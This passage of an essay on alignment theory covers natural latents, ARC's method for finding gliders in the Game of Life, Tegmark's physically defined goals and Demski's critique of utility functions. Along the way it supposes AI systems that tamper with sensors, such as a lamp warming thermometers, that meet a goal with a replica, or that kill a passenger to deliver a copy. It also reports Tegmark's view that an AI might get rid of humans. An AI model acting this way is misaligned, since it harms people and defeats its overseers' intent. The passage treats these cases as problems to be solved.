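Wentworth and David Lorell later worked out when such a concept is sure to have a translation. In *Natural Latents*, two agents, Alice and Bob, have different models of the same world. The theorem concerns two parts of that world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and starts from two assumptions:

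- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Each has a latent variable that accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Once Alice knows the value of hers, learning about $X_1$ tells her nothing more about $X_2$, and the same goes for Bob.

Alice then has a guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if someone could work out hers from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. For Alice's variable $\Lambda$, the full conditions are

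$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

Suppose the greenhouse has a seed tray at each end. The trays are either both warm or both cold, and each may or may not contain a slug, independently of the other. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the complete states of the trays. If Alice's variable is the temperature, it meets the conditions. Bob might use the first tray's complete state instead, but that state determines the temperature, so Alice's concept can be translated into his. If Alice had used the complete state and Bob only the temperature, she could not have worked out from his concept whether the tray had a slug.

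The proof uses the fact that Bob's variable accounts for everything the two trays share, so it must contain anything that can be worked out from each tray alone. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his variable, or $X_2$, so Alice's concept is guaranteed a translation only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it.

The theorem also has an approximate version, which covers more realistic cases. For example, any reasonably large portion of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same estimate of its temperature. Or suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches usually give the same result. Someone who saw only the second batch would have an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. According to the theorem, someone who knew the coin's bias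 would have an uncertainty of at most roughly 0.12 bits about the first result.

Many concepts won't meet the conditions, even roughly. An exact natural latent exists only when the two parts obey a strict constraint, such as having the same temperature, and are otherwise independent. Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the world into parts, and the theorem doesn't determine which of their words refer to which latents.

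Natural latents don't prevent tampering either. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the readings of two thermometers. By the second condition, either reading alone determines the latent, so shining a lamp on both thermometers would produce the same value as warming the bed. To refer to the plants, the agent has to apply the theorem to parts of the greenhouse itself, and its model must already contain those parts.

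*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes researchers in this area for reusing the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the debate is about such values. A commenter doubted that even "chair" would qualify, since chairs may have little in common except that one person can sit on them.

### Finding a glider

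*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tries to identify a hidden cause in a much simpler world. The Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes at every step according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. The example involves hypothetical scientists who know none of this and have only two sensors, A and B, which are 25 cells apart on a diagonal and fire when their own cells are alive.

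Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps. This actually happens on 0.01% of steps, 100 times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B, and call it a glider. They then train a model to predict the sensor readings. They don't know that the model does this by filling a grid at random and simulating the rules.

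ARC proposes to find gliders in the model by looking for the reason it produces so many of these A–B patterns. If every cell were independent, there would be no such reason. But sometimes the five cells of a glider appear by chance on the diagonal, nothing gets in the way, and the glider passes A and then, 25 × 4 = 100 steps later, B. A crude estimate of the rate of such events is 0.004%, which is less than half the observed rate but 40 times what coincidence would produce.

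When a new A–B pattern occurs, the scientists can check whether these events happened in the simulation. If so, a glider caused it. If a machine set off both sensors, the readings would be the same but the explanation wouldn't apply. An agent whose goal was to send a glider from A to B would therefore have no reason to build such a machine.

Real explanations would be messier. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, and another pattern, the acorn, accounts for the rest. ARC's current approach is to look for any explanation that covers nearly all of the correlation in the training data but doesn't cover the new case. An explanation that leaves out acorns meets this test, so the scientists would treat sensor readings caused by an acorn as suspect.

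This strictness can exclude real gliders. The original explanation starts with five cells appearing at random, so it doesn't cover gliders from a "glider gun", a structure that emits them one after another. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of both sensors firing, which would be the glider itself rather than whatever produced it. ARC isn't sure this will work, partly because it isn't clear what a correlation between A and B means in a single case.

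ARC would identify strawberries in the same way, as the usual reason that a certain shape, colour and flavour go together. A strawberry that a robot picks from a field would count, but a convincing imitation wouldn't. An atom-for-atom replica wouldn't count either, because a copying machine, rather than the way strawberries usually grow, would explain why its properties go together. ARC thinks this is the right result, because people who ask an AI to take them somewhere don't want it to kill them and build a perfect copy at the destination.

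That is a good reason to care about a person's history, but someone who just wants dessert might be happy with the replica. Both people could have learned the word "strawberry" from the same examples, so the method needs further information about which parts of the usual cause matter to the person who set the goal.

### Goals in physical quantities

An agent could try to avoid everyday concepts. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines programming an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks that any goal based on our present understanding, such as making human life more meaningful, might turn out to be undefined too. He argues that, of the goals we can program now, only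 those stated in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined.

Tegmark then looks for a physical quantity worth maximising and doesn't find one. Maximising entropy would lead to a uniform universe in which nothing changes. Other candidates are the share of all matter in the form of human beings (or the bacterium *E. coli*), the number of future options, the AI's ability to predict what happens next, and the universe's capacity for computation. Tegmark also questions maximising the amount of consciousness, measured as integrated information, by asking whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering would be better than 9 billion happy ones.

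Tegmark thinks that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics. An AI whose goal was to solve such a problem could therefore probably do better by getting rid of us.

The objection to these goals seems right, but defining a goal in physical quantities only guarantees that it survives new theories if physics is complete, and Tegmark accepts that we don't yet fully know its laws. The agent in de Blanc's paper on ontological crises had a goal about atoms and still lost it when it adopted quantum physics. "Matter in the form of human beings" also needs a rule for what counts as a human being, which brings back the everyday concept.

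An everyday concept can survive a new scientific explanation, though nothing guarantees that it will. The concept of heat survived when physicists explained heat as the motion of particles. The example of souls shows that a concept can fail, but each one has to be judged separately.

### Utility without complete worlds

Tegmark assumes that a fully defined goal must give a value to every possible arrangement of particles. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski calls a similar view "reductive utility" and rejects it. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function gives each one a number that a computer could calculate. If an agent cares about beauty, its utility function must then include a way to detect beauty in a list of facts about quarks.

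Demski's proposal to give utilities to events instead of complete worlds comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory, the agent can always divide an event into more specific ones, so the theory doesn't require a complete description of the world.

This doesn't bring back the lamp problem. If warm plants have a utility of 1 and cold plants 0, the consistency rule for dividing events gives the event "the keeper uses the lamp" a utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Adding "and the display reads 'warm'" to the event doesn't change its utility.

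Demski also wants to allow goals that no computer could evaluate for a complete world. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pushing a button on any day, however late, and −10 if it never does. A program that read through the whole future, day by day, would never finish if the agent didn't push the button. But the agent only needs an expectation that it can update as it goes along. Say it starts with a 1/2 chance of never pushing, 1/4 of pushing on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After three days without pushing, the chance that it ever will has fallen to 1/9, and its expected utility is 10 × 1/9 − 10 × 8/9 ≈ −7.8. (Pushing the button immediately is worth 10, so it would do that.)

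Kosoy, who reviewed the essay, doubted that we need goals like this and pointed out that the expectations may also be impossible to calculate. If someone picks a computer program at random and the button gets pushed only when the program halts, no algorithm can calculate the chance that the button is ever pushed.

Kosoy also thought that an agent could keep an ordinary utility function without defining it over quarks. The function could use the terms in which the goal makes sense, such as people or plants, and the agent would learn physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave. Demski wasn't convinced that human values have one fixed set of terms. An economist and a hippie divide the world up differently, and people may have to reconcile the values of both. Demski saw no reason to assume that they would ever finish doing so.
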